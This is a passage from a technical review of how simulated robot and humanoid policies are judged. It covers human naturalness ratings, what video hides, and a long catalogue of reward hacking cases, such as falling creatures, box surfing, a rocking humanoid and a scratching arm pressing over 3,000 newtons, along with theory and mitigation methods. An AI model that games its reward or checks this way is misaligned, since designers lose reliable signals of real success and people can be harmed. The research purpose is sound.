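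The gap was narrower for the target poses, where raters preferred Meta Motivo in 69% of comparisons and TD3 in 6%, and considered the two equally good in 20%. It is unclear which completed these tasks more often, because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text says that TD3 succeeded more often, while an appendix says that raters gave Meta Motivo the higher success rate. TD3 was far ahead on the automatic measure.

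The raters judged success and human-likeness separately, sometimes calling Meta Motivo's movement human-like on tasks where they thought it had failed. On nine further tasks that combined walking with raising the arms to given heights, Meta Motivo earned 74% as much return as TD3, but about 98% of the raters found its movement more natural.

These majorities are too large to be due to chance, but they partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison. Meta Motivo had learned from recordings of people and TD3 had not, so Meta Motivo was likely to look more human. Keeping the best-scoring of three TD3 policies may also have favoured strange movements that earned a high return. Raters would also need to see a policy trained on the same recordings by another method, such as an adversarial motion prior, to show whether Meta Motivo's training method adds anything beyond the recordings.

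*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) describes a similar study of a humanoid with 56 controllable joints. Its method, Puppeteer, has two levels. The lower level learns to follow 836 recorded human motions. For each task, the upper level then learns where the head, hands and feet should go, and the lower level moves the joints accordingly. The researchers compared Puppeteer with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learned every task from the reward alone.

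Forty-six students from several universities and disciplines compared pairs of clips about ten seconds long. They found the two methods equally natural in 4% of answers and TD-MPC2 more natural in 0%, so they preferred Puppeteer in about 96%. Even if each student is counted as only one rating, zero out of 46 would put the share of such people who prefer TD-MPC2 below about 8%.

On seven of the eight tasks, the two methods earned similar returns, so progress alone doesn't explain the preference for Puppeteer. The exception was stair climbing, where TD-MPC2 earned more by rolling up the stairs while Puppeteer walked. The preference for Puppeteer was especially strong on this task. The students judged naturalness and had no separate question about completion, so it is unclear whether they disliked the style of rolling or thought it didn't count as climbing.

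The researchers also looked for measurements that could be used in place of human ratings. On a hurdles task, the humanoid controlled by Puppeteer kept its torso at an average height of 96 centimetres, compared with 86 under TD-MPC2, and its training episodes lasted longer, averaging 101 steps against 71. Such measurements are easy to make and repeat, but they capture only part of what the students saw. A humanoid can keep its torso high while waving its arms about, and episode length, averaged over the whole of training, mainly reflects how soon the humanoid fell while it was still learning.

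### Ratings against benchmark scores

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines whether a benchmark score can replace human ratings. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips, from 22 tasks, of policies produced by the automatic reward-design methods that BIRD compares. They rated completion for every clip and naturalness for 214, both on five-point scales. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose.

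Each clip also had a benchmark score calculated from the same filmed episode. The table shows the rank correlation between this score and the completion ratings. A correlation of 1 means both put the clips in the same order, and 0 means there is no relation. Meta-World has tabletop tasks for a robot arm, while in Assistax a robot arm helps a person with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

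| Tasks | Clips | Number of tasks | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gymnasium bodies | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |
| All | 257 | 22 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.76) |

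The raters' and benchmarks' overall averages are almost identical, but only because differences in opposite directions cancel out. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. They saw the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from that distance whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark, which rewards a humanoid for staying upright and moving forwards even if it doesn't look like it is walking or crawling.

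An estimate from many clips can still be imprecise if the clips come from few tasks. The seventy Assistax clips come from five tasks, and resampling those tasks gives an interval that runs from no relation to a strong one. HumanoidBench has only two tasks, too few to resample, so its interval comes from resampling clips and is probably too narrow.

The two raters' scores correlated more strongly on completion (0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). These correlations come from the clips that both people rated, only 24 for completion and 17 for naturalness. A rough calculation puts the first correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.8, so the difference could be chance. The raters gave identical scores less often on completion (42% of shared clips) than on naturalness (53%). On completion, they mostly put the clips in the same order but used the scale slightly differently,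 which lowers exact agreement while hardly affecting the correlation.

How well people agree on naturalness also depends on what they are watching. Most people know what walking looks like, but few have firm expectations about how a robot arm should open a drawer. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

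Naturalness and completion ratings were closely correlated (0.83) across the 214 clips that had both, as expected, since a policy that fails badly seldom looks natural. The naturalness question is most useful for clips in which the policy succeeded. Of the 75 clips with a completion rating of at least 0.75, 11 had a naturalness rating of 0.25 or less and would have passed if judged on completion alone.

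The study's eleven examples are enough to show that some successful policies move unnaturally, and anyone who doubts the ratings can watch the clips. The study can't show that about 15% of successful policies do so, because the developers chose clips to cover a range of scores instead of drawing them at random. It also can't show what people in general consider natural, since both raters knew the tasks well and had helped to write the paper. The choice of raters matters much more for borderline cases than for a walk that nearly everyone would call absurd.

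The developers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion in the same clips, and measured how far its ratings and the human ones were from the benchmark score. The human ratings were off by about 0.23 on average whether the policy scored low, middling or high. The model's ratings were about as accurate as the human ones for low-scoring policies and slightly more accurate for middling ones, but their average error rose to about 0.42 for high-scoring policies. It would therefore be hard to tell a good policy from a very good one in a reward search that relies on such a judge.

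This measure counts any departure from the benchmark score as an error, even when the benchmark is wrong. If a humanoid earns a high score with a bizarre gait, a judge that marks it down is counted as wrong. Some of the model's 0.42 may therefore reflect justified criticism, although the human raters faced the same problem and stayed closer to the benchmark.

Asking raters how sure they are helps only a little in finding mistakes. High-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark, with an average error of 0.19, but low-confidence ratings (0.27) were slightly closer than medium-confidence ones (0.32). The differences may be due to chance. Checking only the ratings that people felt least sure about would probably miss many errors.

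### What a video hides

Even a careful rater can't see some aspects of a movement in a video, such as whether a robot arm is touching skin gently or dangerously hard. In one Assistax task, an arm scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The table lists other things that are easy to miss and what a researcher could show alongside the video.

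| Hidden quantity | Why raters miss it | What to show with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Force | a light touch and a hard push can look alike | a graph of the contact force, with a safe limit marked |
| Exact speed | the camera often moves with the body | distance marks on the ground and the measured speed |
| Depth | a hand can seem to touch an object while passing in front of it | a second view from the side or above |
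| Brief events | a flip may last only half a second | a slow-motion replay |

The Hopper moves in a single plane, so depth isn't hard to judge, but brief events are. BIRD's raters could pause a clip and watch it loop, but they couldn't rewind it. In BIRD's reward searches, the model judge is given 20 evenly spaced still frames from each run. For an eight-second Hopper run, that would be one frame every 0.4 seconds, so a half-second flip would appear in only one or two frames.

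A judge may not notice that a clip lacks information needed to rate it. In BIRD's study, the model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People discovered the problem when they inspected the clips, and the developers filmed them again. Raters need a "can't tell" button because guesses can't be distinguished from other ratings in the data. BIRD's raters flagged 13 showings as impossible to judge, and the developers excluded them from the analysis.

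There is little reason to ask people to estimate something the simulator can measure exactly. For a backflip, a short program could add up how far the torso turned between take-off and landing and check that only the foot touched the ground. People could then concentrate on what the program can't measure, such as how natural the movement looks. Seeing the measurements could influence that judgement, so it makes sense to ask about naturalness first, with only the video, and then show the measurements when asking whether the backflip was completed.

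### Naturalness in a body that isn't human

For a humanoid, "natural" usually means "like a person", so raters know roughly what to look for. The Hopper has no such model, so one rater might compare it with a kangaroo and another with a pogo stick. BIRD's developers asked only about completion for the Gymnasium bodies, including the Hopper, so their study doesn't show whether people would agree on what a natural hop looks like.

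Even for a humanoid, the most human movement may not be the best. A simulated body can have stronger joints than a person or a different distribution of weight, so it may have a better way of getting off the floor that no person could use. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that human-like policies are sometimes not optimal, and noticed that TD3 tended to reach target poses faster but less gracefully. The slower, more human version is probably right for an animated film, but speed might matter more for a rescue robot.

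When naturalness does matter, there is often a more specific reason. People working near a robot need to predict where it will move next, and a familiar gait makes that easier. Jerky movements may also be a sign that the policy uses more force than necessary or barely keeps its balance. Researchers can ask raters about specific qualities directly. Yuan and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers judge speed, stride and torso height separately from humanness. Raters can answer such questions about any body, and their answers give the designer something specific to change.

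Raters might be asked whether the Hopper turns smoothly during its backflip, lands under control, and avoids movements that don't contribute to the flip. OpenAI's researchers used the word "elegant", which probably covers all three. The designer learns more from a low score for the landing than from a rater calling the flip inelegant.

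## How agents exploit a written reward or the simulator

When a policy earns a high score for a movement that nobody wanted, the designer has to locate the fault before changing anything. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems behaving unexpectedly, most of them told by the researchers involved, and separates faults in the reward from faults in the environment. The designer has to rewrite a faulty reward, but has to fix a bug or add a constraint if the environment lets the agent skip the hard part of the task. For simulated bodies, it helps to divide faulty rewards further into those that leave out a condition the designer took for granted and those that measure a stand-in for the movement.

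### Falling, somersaulting and surfing on a box

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, varying both their bodies and their control networks, and kept those that travelled fastest over the ground. Tall creatures could score well by falling over, because the score didn't require them to produce the travel themselves. A rigid pole 2 metres tall has its centre of mass 1 metre up, so toppling moves the centre of mass about 1 metre sideways without any effort from the joints. To prevent this, Sims let every creature collapse before its test began, running the simulation without friction or joint forces until the centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go.

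A stand-in is something easy to measure that usually accompanies what the designer wants. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Peter Krčah bred creatures to jump. His first stand-in for jumping was the greatest height of the centre of mass, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new winners had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. They scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping. Measuring the lowest point of the whole body at each moment would have prevented this.

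*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions a similar case from 2017, in which the task was to stack blocks. The reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face, which an agent can raise by flipping the block over.

The stand-in can also be a comparison between two policies. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt by Dennis and others to make a simulated robot's controller more robust. Two policies took turns controlling the robot while an adversary program changed the resistance of a joint. The adversary's reward was the gap between the two policies' returns, because a large gap was supposed to indicate a task that was difficult but possible. But the adversary applied noticeably stronger forces to one policy and made the task easier for the other. The gap widened, but the training didn't work. The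 researchers never established how the adversary distinguished the policies. The two may have begun to move through different poses, so that the robot's state revealed which policy was in control.

In other cases, the reward is sound but the simulator allows something that real physics doesn't. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The seekers earned a reward when they could see a hider, which matched the aim of the game. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, where they could look over the wall.

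The agents had no legs, so the simulator moved them by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were on the ground. When a seeker stood on a box and gripped it, this force carried both of them across the floor. A person couldn't move a box this way, because their feet would push it back as hard as their hands pushed it forwards. The designers could have addressed the cause only by changing the rule for applying forces, for example by switching the force off whenever an agent left the ground. Changing the seekers' reward would not have addressed it.

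The causes often combine. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The points were meant to represent progress, but circling earned a high score only because the targets came back and the lagoon was wide enough to turn in. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer has to examine the reward together with the environment.

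### High rewards for flailing and rocking

Current benchmarks have similar faults. The rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covered 67 learned policies for two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling. Nine earned more than 75% of the reward that comes with the benchmark. The raters gave all nine a naturalness score of 2 or less out of 5, and the clips the developers published show humanoids flailing frantically.

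To test whether reinforcement learning had found strange policies just by chance, the developers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies.

The structure of the walking reward helps to explain why. At each step it multiplies three factors:

$$r = \text{posture} \times \text{speed} \times \text{effort}$$

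The posture factor is high when the humanoid stands upright. The speed factor grows as the forward speed approaches 1 metre per second, and the effort factor is highest when the control signals are small. A return of 700 over 1,000 steps counts as success. Because the factors multiply, a humanoid can't make up for a fall with extra speed. But none of them depends on how the legs move or, apparently, on which way the body faces, so hopping backwards can earn as much reward as walking.

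Rocking is more puzzling, because a Hopper's standard reward subtracts backward movement, so rocking earns nothing for speed. A speed factor that never drops below zero does not subtract backward movement, so rocking can earn reward. Suppose the factor rises evenly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 1 metre per second, stays at 1 for higher speeds and is 0 for any backward movement. A humanoid could sway forwards at 1 metre per second for 0.4 seconds, then jerk back at 4 metres per second for 0.1 seconds. It would end up where it started but have the full speed factor 80% of the time. If the other two factors stayed close to 1, it would collect almost 800 points, well above the level for success. Measuring net distance over several seconds would remove this loophole.

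An ordinary walk would also score highly under this reward, but the reward doesn't favor it over the stranger movements, so training ends with whichever high-scoring movement it reaches. The nine clips weren't a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens. The scripted policies are stronger evidence that the reward is faulty, because they don't depend on sampling or on what a learning algorithm happened to find.

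The itch-scratching arm that pressed on a patient with over 3,000 newtons also earned at least 75% of its reference reward. That reward included a term for contact force, along with terms for distance to the target, orientation, speed and control effort. The benchmark also has a separate reward meant to capture what a patient would want, and the same policy scored poorly on it. The return sums the reward over 1,000 steps, so one dangerous moment barely changes it unless the penalty is enormous. If good scratching cannot make up for an injury, it is safer to end the episode, or count it as a failure, whenever the force exceeds a limit.

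### When a stand-in reward can be exploited

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that a stand-in is safe. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The answer follows from writing the return as a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

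where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ measures how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. A change of policy shifts these frequencies, and each reward adds up the shifts with its own weights.

Suppose the true return is distance plus smoothness, and the stand-in is distance alone. A change that adds 1 unit of distance and removes 2 units of smoothness raises the stand-in by 1 and lowers the true return by 1. Such a conflicting change exists whenever the two sets of weights point in different directions. If the agent can shift its behaviour slightly in every direction, as it can when it may choose any mixture of actions, some available policy change will raise the stand-in while lowering the true return. The only safe stand-ins are then those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same return. Potential-based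 shaping is safe because it preserves the true reward's ranking of policies.

The condition about small shifts matters because a designer choosing between only two finished policies, one that walks and one that falls, may be able to rank them correctly by distance alone. Opryshko and colleagues summarise the result as showing that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation.

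The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may never find it, and the loss may be tiny. A conflict between two poor policies also counts as much as one between two good ones. By this definition, almost every practical reward for a moving body is hackable, including many that train good gaits.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens as agents become more capable. They gave agents larger networks, more training, finer control or more accurate observations, and measured both the stand-in reward and the true one. More capable agents often earned more of the stand-in reward and less of the true one. In a traffic simulation, the true aim was to shorten journeys and the stand-in was average speed. Agents with smaller networks let cars merge onto the motorway, but those with larger networks learned to block the slip road,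 which kept the motorway traffic moving fast while the other cars waited.

In some cases, a slightly more capable agent switched to a qualitatively different behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who had tested only the weaker agents would have had no warning from their scores. But none of the tasks involved a jointed body, and the effect didn't appear for every faulty reward. The study gives a reason to repeat old checks after enlarging a network or training for longer, but its results can't be used to predict when a Hopper would switch from flipping to thrashing.

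Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose stand-in rewards because they seem to track the true goal. They measure this tracking as the correlation $\rho$ between the stand-in and true rewards over the situations a base policy visits. In ordinary hopping, for example, a higher torso may usually go with a better hop. Training on the stand-in takes the body into new situations, where the correlation may no longer hold.

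The possible damage has a limit. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. The stand-in consists of a part that follows the true reward, with weight $\rho$, and an unrelated part with weight $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The gain from the unrelated part can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from those of the base policy. Therefore

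$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{stand-in}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

If the stand-in and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the stand-in reward rises by 1 and $\chi^2$ is 1, then the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the policy for visiting different situations from the base policy.

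This guarantee is of little use for teaching a backflip. A policy that only hops is never upside down, so $\chi^2$ becomes infinite as soon as the Hopper turns over, and the guarantee no longer sets a limit. The flip may still go well, but a correlation measured while hopping gives no assurance that it will.

In four small grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty strong enough to rule out an exploit but weak enough to allow the best intended policy. In one, no strength worked in any of ten runs. In another, a suitable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they set up the comparison. These results concern policies that differ greatly from the base policy, so they are weak evidence about small improvements to an existing gait.

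### Gates and push tests that mislead

Suspicion of the reward is not enough if the designer trusts a faulty check. Bora's check on the leg lift, which passed although the hip missed its target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians), shows how much an average can hide. If one joint misses by $e$ for a share $q$ of the movement, and every other error is at most $\epsilon$, then the average over $n$ joints is at most

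$$\bar e \le \frac{q\,e}{n} + \epsilon$$

Bora's program averaged the error over ten joints and the whole movement. The hip was off target by 1.03 radians for about 30% of the movement, which added only 0.3 × 1.03/10 = 0.03 radians to the average, against a limit of 0.25. If every other error was at most 0.05 radians, the hip could have missed by up to 6.7 radians, more than a full turn, and the program would still have raised the target.

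Requiring the humanoid not to fall made no difference, since it kept both feet on the ground and was in no danger of falling. The rules allowed one increase about every 42 iterations, and the program's log shows the seven increases came 41 to 44 iterations apart, which suggests the check passed every time. A check that always passes provides no information about the skill, so Bora recommends counting how often such a check blocks an increase and distrusting any that never does.

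A check can also be impossible to pass. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but at half height the reference movement kept it in the air for only about 30%. Playing the reference movement through the simulator before training reveals this kind of mistake.

A push test went wrong in a different way, because of its timing. Bora reset all the simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them. They had all started walking at the same moment, so each push hit every robot at the same point in its stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second knocked over only 50%. The weak push may have arrived just as the robots were about to shift their weight, and the strong one when they were well placed to take a step. Testing more robots this way would only have given more precise results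 for those same points in the stride.

Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than a full step cycle. The table shows the share of robots that fell across pushes from four directions.

| Robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

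Stronger pushes now knocked over more robots, and an apparent difference between left and right disappeared. Each test used 32 robots, so the smaller changes in the table could be partly due to chance, but the original reversal clearly came from an error in the method.

The way a program summarises such results can also mislead. One version of the test reported the strongest push that no robot fell from in at least one direction, so it gave a good result even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another direction. A claim that a robot withstands pushes from every side has to be based on the direction in which it performs worst.

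### Checking a written reward

These cases suggest an order for checking a reward, starting with what takes the least work.

1. **Watch the policy at several stages of training.** An exploit can replace a good movement late in a run, so a video from the middle isn't enough. The designer should switch off the random variation that training adds to the actions. In Bora's training logs, the lifted foot reached 61% to 69% of its target height, but without the random variation the policy never lifted it. Random ankle movements had tipped the loaded foot onto its toe, which raised the point that the program was measuring.

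2. **Record each term of the reward separately.** If the total rises while the speed term stays flat, the body is collecting its points elsewhere. For the hand-written backflip formula, a large contribution from backward rotation at a low torso height would suggest spinning near the ground. The logs can't reveal a condition that has no term, however. When Bora's humanoid twisted its waist to the limit, every recorded statistic improved.

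3. **Plot the reward against a measure that played no part in training.** For a backflip, this could be the number of complete turns that end with only the foot on the ground. The two should rise together, and a reward that keeps climbing while the count falls points to an exploit. The measure mustn't share the reward's weakness. Average forward speed would be a poor check on the HumanoidBench walking reward, because the backward-facing hop does well on both.

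4. **Write some cheats and score them.** The designer can script a body that topples, rocks, spins on the ground or stands still, and calculate its return. This takes no training. If a cheat scores nearly as well as the intended movement, the designer should fix the reward even if no trained policy has exploited it yet. A poor score for a few scripts proves less, since training tries far more movements than a person can think of.

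5. **Change the physics settings and run the policy again.** The designer can shorten the time step, stiffen the contacts, alter the friction or switch on collisions that the engine normally ignores. A movement that depends on an error in one setting should get much worse.

The time step deserves particular attention. Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, because his early simulator accumulated errors during fast movements. The simplest way to advance a simulation, Euler's method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a spring, each step then multiplies its energy by

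$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2$$

where $f$ is the number of swings per second and $h$ is the length of a step. At five swings per second and steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by about 10% per step and reaches 2.6 times its original value after a tenth of a second. With steps half as long, it reaches only 1.6 times. A creature that swims on this free energy will slow down noticeably when the designer shortens the step. MuJoCo uses a more stable method, but fast movements and hard contacts can still produce errors.

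Changing the simulator's settings is an imperfect test. Box surfing would survive a shorter time step, because it relies on a rule about forces, not a numerical error. A legitimate movement may also fail, since a policy trained with one amount of friction can slip when the friction changes. It therefore helps to run the same test on a second policy that moves in an ordinary way. If only the suspicious movement collapses, the simulator is probably the cause. Retraining under the new settings is slower but clearer, because it shows whether the odd movement is still worth learning.

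### Attempts at prevention in 2026

Opryshko and colleagues tried to prevent exploitation during training. Their method, MCVL, first trains a reward model and a value function on movements with random actions, which seldom trigger an exploit. It then checks any new step whose reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction:

1. The program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without it.
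2. It runs both copies and scores their behaviour with the current reward model and value function.
3. It keeps the step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

They tested this on three Gymnasium bodies after planting a false bonus in each reward:

- **Reacher:** a robot arm gets 50 extra points for keeping its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps.
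- **Ant:** running fast and hitting the ground hard earns ten times the contact force.
- **HalfCheetah:** the body earns extra points for running fast with its front tip close to the ground.

The bonuses for the Ant and HalfCheetah imitate sensors that fail under stress. An ordinary agent learned to seek these bonuses. MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained without them, although training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The performance scores exclude the bonuses, and each result averages ten training runs.

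A much simpler method worked nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues trained the reward model on the random movements, froze it and let the policy learn from its predictions, with no further checks. On all three bodies, average performance matched that of the agent trained without the bonuses. In one of the ten Ant runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed. The elaborate check may make bad runs somewhat rarer, but these three tests give little evidence that it is necessary. Its advantage was clearer in a grid world where the frozen model had learned the goal badly.

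The planted bonuses are also easier to detect than faults usually are, because each is rare, large and absent from the early data. Many real faults are part of the reward from the start. A humanoid that sways at random already gets some reward from the HumanoidBench speed factor, so the reward model would learn to assign reward to swaying. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using the boat race as their example. The program might also discard a legitimate reward. If a backflip were rewarded only on landing, the first successful flip would look like an unexpected bonus.

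Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes trusting uncertain rewards less. The method divides an action's estimated value $\mu$ by a factor that grows with two kinds of disagreement:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among several value networks, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among annotators, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. Singha reports that the method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The test used a ten-by-ten grid with three trap squares, and three scripts in place of human annotators. One script gave erratic rewards at the traps, which created exactly the disagreement that the method is designed to detect.

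The evidence on moving bodies is much weaker. On Walker2d, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while Singha's method stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a separate policy, trained with a penalty on jerky joints, averaged 108. But the return doesn't measure how the body moved. The standard Walker2d reward includes 1 point per step for staying up, so if Singha used it unchanged, a walker that moved forwards and scored 110 must have fallen within about a second. The higher returns might have come from exploiting the physics, as Singha suspects, or from walking for longer. Videos or a count of steps before falling would help settle the question.

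### When an odd gait is a fair solution

If a designer asks for forward movement and gets a sideways shuffle, the surprising result may not be a fault, because the policy did what the task required within the simulator's rules. A Hopper, for instance, has no natural way of moving. Unexpected solutions can also be better than familiar ones. Dharna and colleagues recall that when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and strong players have since adopted the idea.

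The objection is strongest when the designer never had a preference about style. Opryshko and colleagues define reward hacking as a change that raises the training reward while lowering the return under the intended reward. If nobody has decided whether a shuffle is acceptable, the intended reward is incomplete, and there is no fact yet about whether the shuffle is a hack. Low naturalness ratings don't settle this, because they measure what raters expected.

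It is much weaker for some of the movements described above. A humanoid that rocks in place goes nowhere, so it isn't walking, even in an unusual way. Someone who asks a robot to scratch an itch without mentioning force has not agreed to 3,000 newtons. The box-surfing trick would fail outside the simulator, which matters if the designer wants a real robot but not if the aim is to win that game.

When it is unclear whether an odd movement is a fault, the designer can write down what is wrong with it without using the word "odd". Answers such as "it damages the knee", "it can't turn" and "viewers will laugh at it" each suggest a new reward term or test. If the designer can't name a problem, the gait may be worth keeping.

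## How a learned reward or a judge is misled

When the reward is learned from people's judgements, nobody has to write a formula that covers every condition. But the reward then comes from a network fitted to a limited number of judgements, and training exploits the network's errors just as it would exploit a gap in a formula.

The reward model may predict the judge's preferences incorrectly and give a high reward to a movement that the judge has never seen and would reject. More answers from the same judge can correct this error. The judge may also mistakenly approve of a movement because it looks right in the clip, and the reward model then learns to predict that approval accurately. If the clips fool the judge in this way, more answers only reinforce the mistake.

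### How training leaves the judged movements behind

Suppose somebody wants the Hopper to stand still on its foot. In the early clips, it is either briefly upright, with its torso at a height of about 1.2, or lying on the ground, with its torso at about 0.3. The judge prefers the upright clips. Many rules fit these preferences, and one of the simplest is that a higher torso is better.

Say the reward model gives 0.1 points per step for each unit of height. Over a 60-step clip, a standing Hopper earns 7.2 points and a fallen one 1.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the standing clip a 99.5% chance of being preferred, so the model agrees with the judge on almost every pair so far. Training then goes wrong in three steps:

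1. The policy learns to stay up, as intended, because standing earns more than lying down.
2. Random variation in the torques produces a small bounce. The torso rises above 1.2, the predicted reward goes up, and training makes bounces more likely.
3. The bounces grow until the torso averages 1.4. A clip now earns 8.4 points, and the model gives it a 77% chance of being preferred to standing still.

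None of the stored answers contradicts this prediction, because no early clip showed a bounce. If the judge now compares a bouncing clip with a standing one and picks the standing one, the loss for that pair is 1.46, compared with less than 0.01 for a typical early pair. Training then reduces the loss by fitting a rule that agrees with both the early answers and the new one, such as rewarding height but penalising vertical speed. Collecting more answers only at the start can't provide this correction.

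Training tends to find movements that the reward model overrates, even if the model is right about most movements. Suppose 100 movements are equally good and the model's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model will overrate the movement it scores highest by about 2.5 points. A policy can choose among far more than 100 movements, so the error can be larger.

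When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

### Reward models that fit the answers for the wrong reasons

Testing a reward model on comparisons it has not trained on can badly mislead a designer about whether the model is good, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They recorded 324 attempts at each task by an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A script compared every pair of attempts, which gave 52,326 answers. They trained a reward model on these answers and then used it to train a policy, with no further comparisons.

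There were three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person or scratches their itch. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
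| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The new pairs came from the same kind of attempts as the training pairs, so they tested the model only on familiar movements. In Reacher, the recorded arm happened to move slightly faster in good states than in bad ones, so the reward model learned to add a little reward for joint speed. This hardly affected its accuracy. The policy then learned to fold the arm and spin it far faster than in any recorded attempt, which made the small reward for speed a large one. The spinning scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the expert's reaching scored 3.4.

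The feeding arm went wrong because its reward model learned to favour a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, as most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. A spoon behind the person's head therefore scores better than one at the mouth, because its distance is negative.

Removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help on the feeding task, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter there and the model had only used it wrongly. A larger reward network did not reliably help either. When the script erred mostly on close pairs, the policies became much worse, even though fewer than 3% of its answers were wrong and the model's accuracy on new pairs stayed high.

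HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the reward model no longer scored the policy trained on it clearly higher than the expert's. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends mostly on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. A backflip is probably harder to learn correctly, because no single number in the Hopper's observation shows whether a full turn ended in a landing.

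Because the script gave all its answers in advance, these results don't show that the same errors would persist if a judge watched throughout training. A person would presumably have marked down the spinning arm the first time it appeared. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to fetch the coin.

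### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

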